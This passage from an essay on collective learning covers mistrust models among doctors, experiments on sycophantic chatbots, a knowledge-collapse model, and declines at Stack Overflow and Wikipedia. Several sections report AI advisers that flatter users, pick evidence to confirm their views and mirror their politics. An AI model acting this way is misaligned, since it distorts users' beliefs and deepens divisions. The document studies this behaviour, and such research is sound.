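new belief = old belief + weight × (belief she would reach with full trust − old belief)

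In one of the paper's examples, a doctor starts with a belief of 0.6 that the new treatment, B, is the better one. B succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. She tries it on ten patients and succeeds with seven, which raises her belief to 0.88. The table shows what happens to a colleague who started at 0.3.

| m | Colleague's belief afterwards | Weight she gives to the next results |
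|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 14% |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0% |

When m is 2 or more, the good results move both doctors towards the truth but leave them further apart, because the believer moves more. The colleague therefore trusts the next results less. When m is 2.5, she ignores the believer's results entirely after one round. She still prefers the old treatment and produces no results on B herself, so she has no evidence that could change her mind.

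Once the believers are certain, they can no longer influence anyone whose belief is below 1 − 1/m. If m is 2, that is everyone who still prefers the old treatment.

O'Connor and Weatherall ran the model with 2 to 20 doctors and many combinations of settings. Of the runs, 40% ended with everyone agreeing on the better treatment, 10% with everyone agreeing on the worse one, and 50% with a lasting split, which could mean a single permanent holdout. They warn against taking the percentages too seriously because they depend on the settings. When doctors trusted everyone equally, no run ended in a split.

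When mistrust was milder, with m at 1, the doctors always agreed in the end but took two to three times as long on average. Stronger mistrust left more doctors holding the false belief. The outcome was usually even worse when doctors treated distant colleagues' results as a reason to believe the opposite.

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to several questions at once. In it, a doctor who disagrees with a colleague about one treatment also discounts the colleague's results on others, so doctors can split into factions that share opinions on unrelated questions.

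O'Connor and Weatherall's real-world example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors think the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help. Most disagree, citing controlled trials in which long courses had no benefit. Both sides treat patients and can read the same studies, but the majority regards the minority as quacks, and the minority suspects its critics of serving industry. The model shows that mistrust could cause such a split without any bias or bad faith, but not that it caused this one.

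Discounting a source sometimes helps, as it did for the doctors in Holman and Bruner's model when they faced a dishonest drug company. Those doctors judged a source by its results. The doctors in O'Connor and Weatherall's model judge a colleague by her opinion instead, which is easier but shuts out honest people who disagree.

### Camps that never meet

A flattering adviser could produce similar discounting between people who have no contact with each other. It might happen like this:

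1. A journal publishes results that favour the new treatment.
2. A doctor who doubts the treatment asks her adviser about them and mentions her doubts.
3. The adviser lists the study's weaknesses, such as its short follow-up. Everything on the list may be true.
4. She gives the results less weight than they deserve.
5. When later results favour the old treatment, the adviser raises no such objections, and she counts them in full.
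6. A doctor who likes the new treatment goes through the same steps in reverse.

The two doctors can stay divided even if both see every published result, provided each discounts results that go against her current view heavily enough. Suppose B is the better treatment and succeeds 51% of the time, and would succeed 49% of the time if it were the worse one. The sceptical doctor moves towards B, on average, only if the good results still outweigh the bad ones after she has discounted the good ones.

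| How the results reach her | Discount that stops her moving towards B |
|---|---|
| One patient at a time | 4% |
| Reports on 100 patients | About 40% |
| Reports on 1,000 patients | About 80% |

If she hears about patients one by one, a discount of just over 4% is enough to lead her away from the truth, even though she sees as much evidence as anyone and most of it favours B. In a large report, the good and bad results largely cancel out before the adviser comments on them, so misleading her takes much more flattery. The doctor who likes B becomes certain of it whatever her discount, so two people with identical evidence can become certain of opposite things.

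Flattery also removes a safeguard against error. In Zollman's model, doctors who use a new treatment that is worse than the old one eventually learn this from its results, but a flattering adviser could keep them using it by explaining away each bad month.

O'Connor and Weatherall's doctors have to know what their colleagues think before they can distrust them. The split between the two doctors here is harder to repair because neither needs to know that anyone disagrees. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to write an evidence survey that both sides might trust. But the two doctors may still read the survey differently if each asks a flattering adviser what to make of it.

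Camps can form even if the adviser never criticizes unwelcome evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider an adviser that only supplies examples consistent with the user's guess. Suppose the evidence gives one explanation a 70% chance and its rival 30%, and that 70 of 100 people propose the first and 30 the second. Each person then receives examples that fit their own explanation. If they take these for a fair sample, they grow more confident with each example, until 70 people are nearly certain of the first explanation and 30 of the second. The group's average belief hasn't changed, so it is no closer to the truth. A fair sample would have led all 100 to the right answer.

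*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies a chatbot that chooses whatever information, true or false, most strengthens the view its user has just stated. According to United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket*, even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief. But in the basic version of the model, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. How far the result applies to real users therefore depends in large part on whether they expect flattery and allow for it.

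### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, who tried to discover a rule from sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example from a chatbot.

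| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People were five times as likely to find the rule when they saw random examples, which took no account of their guess. Examples chosen to contradict the guess helped much less than random ones, and the difference between contradicting and confirming examples could be due to chance. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about which examples to give, and 11.8% found the rule. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from the examples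 people see, and praise alone may matter less.

The task was abstract, and people couldn't propose numbers of their own to test. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studied opinions that people already held. In three experiments, 3,285 Americans had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Chatbots told to validate people's views made those views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots told to challenge them had the opposite effect. People thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

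*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third experiment in which some chatbots gave facts for or against the person's view, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made people enjoy the conversation. Making a chatbot less flattering would therefore do little good if it still selected facts to suit the user's view.

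The researchers had told these chatbots to flatter. They also tested standard versions without such instructions, which had no effect on political attitudes, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026).

Flattery may also weaken links between people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In its experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made users less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, one of which followed people for three weeks and found that flattering AI changed how they approached their closest relationships.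 That finding is about close relationships, but a doctor who has got used to agreement may also find a sceptical colleague more tiresome to consult.

### How far ordinary advisers adapt to their users

A chatbot might flatter a user more after months of conversation than at the start. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, tested this with real conversations. In the study, 38 American students used a chatbot for about two weeks and asked it an average of 90 questions each.

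Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short profile drawn from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with profile (percentage points) |
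|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The models may have agreed more for reasons other than tailoring. Three of them also became more agreeable when Jain and colleagues gave them unrelated, machine-written conversations. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how agreeable it was. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the student. If so, a product that tells its model to personalize answers may make it more agreeable, even when the aim is to fit advice to the user's situation.

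The results for political views look more like real tailoring. When two of the models explained government policies, students who rated a model's summary of their politics as accurate also found its explanations closer to their own views. Giving a model the student's history made no difference by itself. The study had only 38 students and used models from 2025 with profiles built for the research, so its results don't show how commercial memory features behave today.

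*AI Pandering* (2026) found stronger adaptation in ChatGPT and Grok. Language models played users with various political outlooks, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. According to La Banca (2026), researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil also found that models with information about a user's politics tend to mirror those politics.

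If an adviser gives two users different confidence in the same fact, the users disagree about evidence they both already have. Something similar happens to O'Connor and Weatherall's doctors, except that here the adviser discounts the evidence.

### Evidence that chatbots bring people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the most direct test of whether flattering advice drives people apart, and found that it brought them closer together. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included forecasting the stock market, investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. They then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one told to be more sycophantic.

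The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than deciding alone.

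A chatbot can flatter its users and still bring their views closer together. Suppose two people hold views of 1 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and an impartial adviser would say 5. A flattering adviser goes halfway to meet each of them, saying 3 to the first and 7 to the second. If each person moves a quarter of the way towards the advice, they end up at 1.5 and 8.5, so the gap shrinks from 8 to 7. Impartial advice would have shrunk it to 6. Flattery drives people apart only if the advice is more extreme than the person's own view. An adviser that gives arguments for only one side, like some of those in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, can have that effect.

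Conlon and Schwardmann think people also learned something useful. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Opinions converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments or stated more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, so that only unusual amounts mislead them. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which supports this explanation. But people have little reason to defend their first answer to a stranger's stock-market puzzle, and a scientist may hold on to her own theory more firmly.

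Other evidence also points towards moderation. John Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026) used tens of thousands of survey responses to examine how chatbots steer conversations about politics. All the chatbots he tested nudged people from extreme positions towards moderate views closer to those of experts. An article in UnHerd (2026) called his analysis "at best, questionable". Even if chatbots do steer conversations this way, people may not change their opinions.

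A chatbot designed to persuade can also change people's minds. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, talking with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Conlon and Schwardmann list the experiment among studies of AI engineered to persuade, so it doesn't show that ordinary AI advisers successfully challenge their users.

Moderate advice can be wrong, and agreement with experts helps a group only if the experts are right. In the 1960s, an adviser that steered everyone towards expert opinion on ulcers would have steered them away from the correct idea that bacteria cause many ulcers.

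### Closer opinions and firmer confidence

The two sets of findings are compatible. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's choices became more similar, and they grew more confident that they had chosen well. People could hear much the same facts, framed in much the same way, while each became surer of a slightly different conclusion.

How an AI frames a question can depend on the product. In a Washington Post test reported by Digital Trends (*ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, 2026), OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers to 80% of political questions, while Google's Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers. People who use the same product may come to frame a question similarly even if they disagree on the answer.

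Greater confidence can matter more than a smaller gap. Suppose two doctors put a treatment's success rate at 70% and 30%, and each holds her estimate as firmly as if it rested on ten patients. An adviser moves them to 60% and 40%, but also flatters them, so that each now holds her estimate as firmly as if it rested on 100 patients. Both then see the results of 100 real patients, half of them successes. By the formula from Zollman's 2010 model, their estimates become:

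| | One doctor | The other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adviser | 51.8% | 48.2% | 3.6 points |
| With the adviser | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

The adviser halved their disagreement at first but nearly tripled what was left after the evidence came in.

Confidence is fine when it comes from evidence. If the adviser had instead told both doctors about 90 more real patients, half of them successes, their estimates would have moved to 52% and 48%. They would have been just as confident, but would have almost agreed. So if people who have received the same facts become much surer but stay far apart, some of their confidence probably came from something other than those facts.

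### A test for useful variety

Variety of opinion is easy to measure but is a poor guide to whether a group is learning. A better test is whether people are gathering different evidence, and whether others see that evidence and take it into account. For example, if personalized advice has left ten doctors evenly divided over the new treatment, the split alone does not show whether they are learning from each other.

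| What the doctors do | Do they gather different evidence? | Does it reach the others? |
|---|---|---|
| Five use each treatment and share their results | Yes | Yes |
| Five use each treatment but keep their results private | Yes | No |
| Five use each treatment and share results, but each side discounts the other's | Yes | It arrives but changes little |
| All ten use the old treatment and disagree about the new one | No | There is nothing new to share |

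An opinion poll would give the same result in all four cases, but the group is likely to settle on the better treatment only in the first.

Advice fitted to people's situations does well on the first question but can fail the second in a less obvious way. If the adviser recommends a new treatment only for elderly patients, the treatment's success rate will reflect the patients' age as well as the treatment's effect. A doctor with younger patients may hear the results but be unable to use them. To separate the two effects, some doctors with similar patients need to try different treatments, but an adviser that fits its advice perfectly would recommend the same treatment to all of them.

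Staiman and Zhou suggest a test anyone can run, which is to ask the adviser the same question in a personalized account and in a temporary chat without memory, and see whether the answers differ only in tone or also in their sources, uncertainty and conclusions. A group of doctors may learn something if the adviser suggests different treatments because their patients differ, but the adviser helps divide them into camps if it describes the same trial as strong to one doctor and weak to another.

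Flattery can occasionally help collective inquiry. A commenter on Staiman and Zhou's article argued that bias can be useful to society as long as people have different biases, much as stubborn members helped Zollman's groups. A doctor who would have given up the new treatment after two bad months might carry on because her adviser encouraged her, and her later results could show that it works. O'Connor and Weatherall also allow that a temporary split may help a community test both theories. But the doctor's persistence helps only if her colleagues see her results and she changes her mind if they stay bad. Flattering doctors who prefer the old treatment doesn't help in this way, because they aren't testing anything new.

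## Private answers and the public stock of knowledge

In the cases where fewer links helped, people's findings still reached the others eventually, so the group could learn from them. Doctors linked in a ring pass results on slowly, and Derex and Boyd's pairs of players eventually visited each other. But a doctor who settles a question in a private chat may never tell anyone, and then the group can't learn from the answer.

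Suppose ten doctors in Zollman's model start with random beliefs about treatment B, which is very slightly better than the old one, and each works alone. Each has about a 31% chance of sticking with B in the long run, so the chance that at least one of them does is 97%. (A doctor who starts with odds of k to 1 on B eventually drops it with a probability of about 1/k. Averaging over all starting beliefs gives a chance of 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, that she ends up using it.)

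| When the doctors share their results | Doctors using B in the end, on average |
|---|---|
| Every round | 8.9 of 10 |
| Once, after a long delay | 9.7 of 10 |
| Never | 3.1 of 10 |

The delay must be long enough for the doctors still using B to build a convincing record, and meanwhile most of their colleagues use the worse treatment. Until the day of sharing, nobody could tell the second group from the third by watching them work.

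### Advice that replaces learning

The doctors in this example at least keep learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who get such good private advice that they stop learning what they would otherwise have shared.

In their model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge applies to everyone, such as how a disease works. Personal knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Each kind is an estimate of some unknown number, and an estimate counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. An estimate's precision, p, is one divided by its variance, so the chance that it is right is

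G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance and a precision of 4 gives 95%.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of a doctor's personal knowledge. If she makes an effort e to learn, her payoff is

payoff = a × G(X) + b × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α

Here a and b are weights that add up to 1, and α, which is above 1, sets how fast the burden of effort rises. Because the second term is a product, the two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. Personal knowledge has no value alone. For example, a doctor who sees the symptoms but misunderstands the disease can't treat it.

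Her effort produces both kinds:

Y = prior + h × e + A

1/X next period = 1/(X + k × total effort) + drift

The prior is what she would know about the patient anyway, and A is the precision of the AI's advice. The numbers h and k set how much of each kind of knowledge a unit of effort yields. Total effort is the combined effort of everyone whose findings the community pools. Drift is how fast the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date.

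The doctor makes an effort only to help her own patient, because her contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her. Good advice already tells her most of what she needs to know about the patient, so she gains less from extra effort and makes less of it. General knowledge instead increases her effort, because the better she understands the disease, the more she gains from studying the patient.

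### The tipping point

How much she cuts back depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1). If the gain from an extra unit of effort halves, her effort falls to half its previous level when the elasticity is 1, and to a sixteenth when it is 4. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the elasticity is above 4, a community with too little general knowledge can't recover.

The 4 comes from comparing two rates of decline. When X is small, the gain from effort is proportional to √X, so the effort people make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. The effort needed to keep up with drift is proportional to X². If the elasticity is 5 and X falls to a hundredth of its former value, the effort needed falls to a ten-thousandth. The effort people make falls further, to a hundred-thousandth, so knowledge keeps falling.

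The next table works through an example with an elasticity of 5. It shows where a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge ends up. (The settings are a = 0, b = 1, prior = 1, h = 4 and drift = 0.2, and k times the number of people is 500.)

| Precision of AI advice (A) | Effort (no AI = 100) | Personal part right | General part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 77% | 97% | 74% |
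| 0.8 | 14 | 83% | 94% | 77% |
| 1.2 | 2 | 86% | 83% | 71% |
| 1.35 | 0.5 | 87% | 69% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 89% | 0% | 0% |

As advice becomes more precise, it initially improves decisions more than the loss of general knowledge harms them. Welfare, which also counts the burden of effort, peaks at a precision of about 0.8. Above about 1.4, people no longer make enough effort to maintain any general knowledge, and excellent advice about each patient becomes useless.

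The collapse would be slow. If everyone in the example stopped learning at once, the general part would still be right about half the time after ten periods and 18% of the time after a hundred. If the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, and under a mild extra condition welfare is highest when accuracy is limited.

Better pooling of what people learn always helps in this model, because each person's effort then adds to more people's knowledge, and that knowledge makes further effort more worthwhile. But the protection grows slowly with the size of the community. With α at 1.2, as in the table, making an already very large community ten times larger raises the precision it can tolerate by only about 0.9.

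Pooling can't backfire here the way it did among Zollman's doctors, because all effort produces evidence about the same thing and a run of bad luck can't make people stop testing the better option.

### Who keeps learning anyway?

The effort column is the weakest part of the argument. In it, people cut their effort by 86% when advice makes the personal part right 83% of the time instead of 77%. That figure follows from an elasticity of 5, but Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity in any real occupation. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call it the pivotal unknown. They expect it to vary widely, since doctors, lawyers and engineers also learn because of licensing rules, legal liability and their reputations. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that training requirements make collapse less likely.

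People also learn for reasons other than practical benefit. *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, a blog post by neosimbionte, argues that people will still choose to make some kinds of effort when convenient alternatives are everywhere. If enough people enjoy understanding a subject, some effort to learn it will continue even when it has no practical benefit.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model contains only identical generations, each of which makes one choice and then leaves. Real communities include older experts who spend much of their time teaching, correcting and preserving what others know. She compares them to grandmothers, whose help in raising children may explain why humans live so long. AI advice doesn't remove these experts' reasons to work, so they keep adding some public knowledge even when beginners make no effort.

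This would remove the zero-knowledge trap, but it wouldn't stop the erosion. The original paper shows that general knowledge still falls as advice improves, even when the community has a fixed outside source of knowledge. Experts also start as beginners, so if beginners stop learning, the supply of experts eventually runs out.

Another doubtful assumption in the model is that the truth drifts without limit, which eventually makes old knowledge worthless. This fits knowledge of which drugs bacteria currently resist much better than it fits anatomy, which the paper also gives as an example of general knowledge. A medical community that stopped learning would fall behind, but its knowledge of anatomy would still be useful.

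Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people have raised similar alarms since Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory, and that those fears proved wrong. They accept that AI differs from writing or printing because it can replace the reasoning itself, so this record is only weak evidence against the model.

### When AI produces public knowledge

The basic model assumes that AI only gives advice about individual cases. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its most vulnerable assumption, citing AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI can also help people publish what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a report.

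AI adds to public knowledge in mathematics too. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2022 AI search that found faster ways to multiply matrices, and more recent AI systems that prove theorems using proof-checking software. In July 2026, Kallel and El Louadi counted models in mathematics and weather prediction among the systems that already produce lasting general knowledge.

A fairly small contribution to general knowledge from AI systems can make a large difference. In the example, suppose they add 14% as much each period as people did before they had AI advice. That alone would keep the general part right 94% of the time. With advice at a precision of 1.5, where the table shows a collapse, doctors would then get both parts right about 83% of the time, more often than in any row of the table.

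Acemoglu and colleagues find that a fixed flow of AI discoveries prevents general knowledge from collapsing completely, but that more accurate advice still reduces it. However, the flow may not stay fixed, since progress that improves advice can also increase discoveries. Kallel and El Louadi add a term for this and conclude that general knowledge can rise as AI improves.

They also consider AI that improves pooling. With α at 1.2, general knowledge still disappears as advice becomes extremely accurate, unless each extra unit of precision multiplies the reach of people's findings by at least about 12.

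AI discoveries can make up for what people stop learning only if the discoveries are in the same field and someone can check them. A computer can check a formal proof, but doctors have to learn from patients whether a treatment works. If doctors keep those results private, an AI can't recover them by reasoning. Private advice is therefore a greater threat to public knowledge in medicine than in mathematics.

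### A halt followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting how accurate AI advice may be. In the first phase of their policy, a regulator blocks the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. In the second phase, the regulator allows advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that maximizes welfare, by adding random noise to any advice that is more accurate.

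The halt is necessary only if general knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, omits this condition and describes both phases as necessary in general.

The model also understates the policy's drawbacks. The paper judges policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so giving people worse treatment during a halt of any finite length doesn't lower a policy's score. The right cap depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. Adding noise to medical advice also means deliberately giving some patients worse treatment to benefit later ones.

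Kallel and El Louadi doubt that governments could enforce a cap. No company wants to make its product worse, countries would have to coordinate, and accuracy has too many dimensions for a regulator to specify easily. They think limits within single professions are more realistic, since some professions already restrict how people give advice.

Robbins would rather pay experienced practitioners to check AI advice and turn the errors they find into better standards. The economist Thiemo Fetzer also favours public institutions that reward checking. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, he argues that markets pay for private predictions and neglect shared knowledge, and that companies and governments that profit from this will resist change. But better pooling, unlike a cap, helps whether the elasticity turns out to be high or low.

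### What happened to Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers ask and answer questions, is the best-documented case of people taking their questions elsewhere. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that in the six months after ChatGPT's release, the site's activity fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The comparison matters because the site was already shrinking. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, separates that long decline from the later arrival of generative AI.

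PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the latest counts from the site's own database.

| Year | New questions | Average change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | – |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −4% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

In July 2026, people asked 1,442 questions on the site, down from 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month. If the 15% yearly decline had continued after 2022, the site would have received about 817,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times as many as it did.

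AI is the most likely main cause of the difference, but perhaps not the only one. Newcomers had long complained of hostile moderation. People also have less reason to use a shrinking site, because fewer members are there to answer.

At first, the site lost mainly familiar questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's launch, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. Had it lasted, this shift would have been good for public knowledge, since the site already had answers to many of the familiar questions. But the site now gets fewer questions a month in total than that increase, so most of the questions that combined topics in new ways must have disappeared too.

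Kallel and El Louadi warn that programmers may still be doing the same reasoning in private chats or company wikis. Whether people have stopped learning or only stopped publishing matters for the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, but in either case someone searching the public record will find less of their reasoning.

A community that loses its easy questions may also lose its future experts. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Junlei Du and colleagues of seven sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. They found that on the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's launch. Committed regulars hardly changed their behaviour, much as Robbins would expect, but fewer newcomers were joining them.

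Experts may also leave public forums. Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations left at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

### Wikipedia's smaller decline

Wikipedia has lost far less. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were down about 8% from the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the foundation blames chatbots and search engines that summarize articles, and fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors.

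Wikipedia was already falling behind the growth of the internet before that. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026) reports that page views have fallen 9% since 2016, while internet use grew by 83%. If the 9% figure counts views in the same way as the figure for the recent drop, readership barely changed from 2016 to 2024, and most of the fall came in the latest year. Henner, who once chaired the foundation's board, is right that the stagnation is older than AI chatbots, but the recent drop still needs an explanation.

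A fall in reading also does less immediate harm than a fall in contributions. One editor can keep a Wikipedia article accurate for millions of readers, whereas each question programmers don't ask on Stack Overflow means one fewer page. However, Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues that found less writing as well as less reading in the areas of Wikipedia where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

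### When models learn from what models wrote

While people publish less, AI-written text is filling the public record, and developers train new models on that record. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models how this affects people's knowledge. It represents the truth as a distribution of ideas, with common ones near the centre and rare ones in the tails. Each person can pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution or pay less for an AI-generated sample that leaves out the tails. The samples people choose form the public's picture of the truth.

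People gain by bringing that picture closer to the truth. Peterson measures the gap between the two by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Rare ideas become more valuable to find as the public neglects them, so people who notice this have a reason to pay for full samples. In the default version of the model, a 20% discount on AI samples still leaves public belief 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does.

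That figure depends on the settings. The damage is large if the AI leaves out everything more than a quarter of a standard deviation from the average, which would be 80% of ideas in a bell curve. It is smaller if AI samples are only slightly cheaper. Without a change of generations, the tails still shrink, but the damage doesn't keep growing.

A narrowed record becomes dangerous when each generation mistakes it for the whole. Suppose an AI omits only the most unusual 5% of ideas, those more than two standard deviations from the average. The next generation takes the remaining ideas for the full range and fits a new bell curve to them, and its AI again omits ideas more than two standard deviations from the average. After five rounds, the spread has almost halved, and ideas as unusual as those the first AI omitted have gone from one in 20 to about one in 7,000.

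Peterson distinguishes knowledge collapse from model collapse, in which AI models trained on earlier models' output lose rare material and eventually produce nonsense. Unlike models, people can choose their sources, so they can look elsewhere if they know that something is missing. Developers can also keep human writing in the training data, which preserves the full range of material under some conditions.

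The loop can form without retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that a model's answers narrow when its searches return documents it wrote itself. A journalist who asks a chatbot for the best films of all time and then writes the article themselves can feed the same loop, and software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article. A private answer therefore enters the public record once its user publishes something based on it.

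*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows why people might keep using AI even as this makes everyone worse off. In the model, two people share the benefits of joint work. In one example, doing her own work lowers a person's payoff by 2 but produces a benefit of 2.25 for each of them, so if both do their own work, each gets 2.5. Using AI lowers the payoff by only 1.5 and at first produces equally good work, so the first person to use it gets 3. But the quality of AI work falls as AI output enters the training data. The population settles when half the people use AI and the average payoff is 2.25, down from the original 2.5.

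People who still do their own work gain as much from it as before but get less from their partners. AI users end up no better off than these people, so everyone is worse off than before. Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens whenever people would have done the work without AI and some of them still do it themselves in the end. If nobody would have done the task without AI, AI use improves welfare or leaves it unchanged.

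The proof depends on the assumption that AI gets worse as more people use it, but so far AI has improved as its use has grown. Wright and colleagues, for example, found that newer models mostly gave a broader range of claims than older ones. This doesn't rule out a loss of rare knowledge in fields where few people still publish, because better training methods could hide that loss for a while.

In the theory of cultural evolution, Rogers' paradox is the finding that easy copying may not make a population better off, because copiers do well only while enough others learn for themselves. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues found that the paradox persists when people can also learn from an AI that tracks the population's average, but disappears when people whose copied answer has failed work out the problem themselves.

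## Ways to keep variety while still sharing results

A group that shares every result can drop the better option too early, but if members share nothing, most of them won't know about that option. To avoid both problems, members need to keep trying different things while still sharing their results. Wu and O'Connor compared ways of doing this in network models and asked which ones a real research community should use.

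| Way to keep variety | Why people keep trying different things | Wu and O'Connor's view |
|---|---|---|
| Limit communication | They have seen different evidence | Against, apart from short separations |
| Rely on stubbornness or mild bias | They give unwelcome evidence too little weight | Against promoting it |
| Reward exploration | They gain money or credit by testing unlikely options | In favour |
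| Allocate effort centrally | A funder pays for work on several options | In favour |

Limited communication and stubbornness both weaken the effect of evidence, so a group is less likely to abandon a good option after a few bad results, but also less likely to abandon a bad option when the results warrant it. Confirmation bias, a tendency to engage mostly with evidence that fits one's beliefs, has the same effect. In simulations, a mild bias made groups more accurate, while a stronger one split them into lasting camps. Wu and O'Connor think encouraging such traits in real scientists is too risky.

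Grants can keep scientists testing an unlikely theory even if nobody believes it, and funders can stop paying once the evidence is in. Wu and O'Connor take their standard from decision theory, where someone who sees all the results should mostly use the option that looks best and occasionally test another. A community could do the same by keeping a few laboratories on the less promising theories and sharing their results with everyone.

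Wu and O'Connor therefore suggest that funders give most of their money to the leading theory, reserve smaller sums for its rivals, and compensate scientists who take on the riskier work. Where experts disagree about which theory is promising, a lottery could choose among the decent proposals, with better odds for the favourites. But public funders can steer only part of the research. In the US, for example, businesses fund 72% of research and development.

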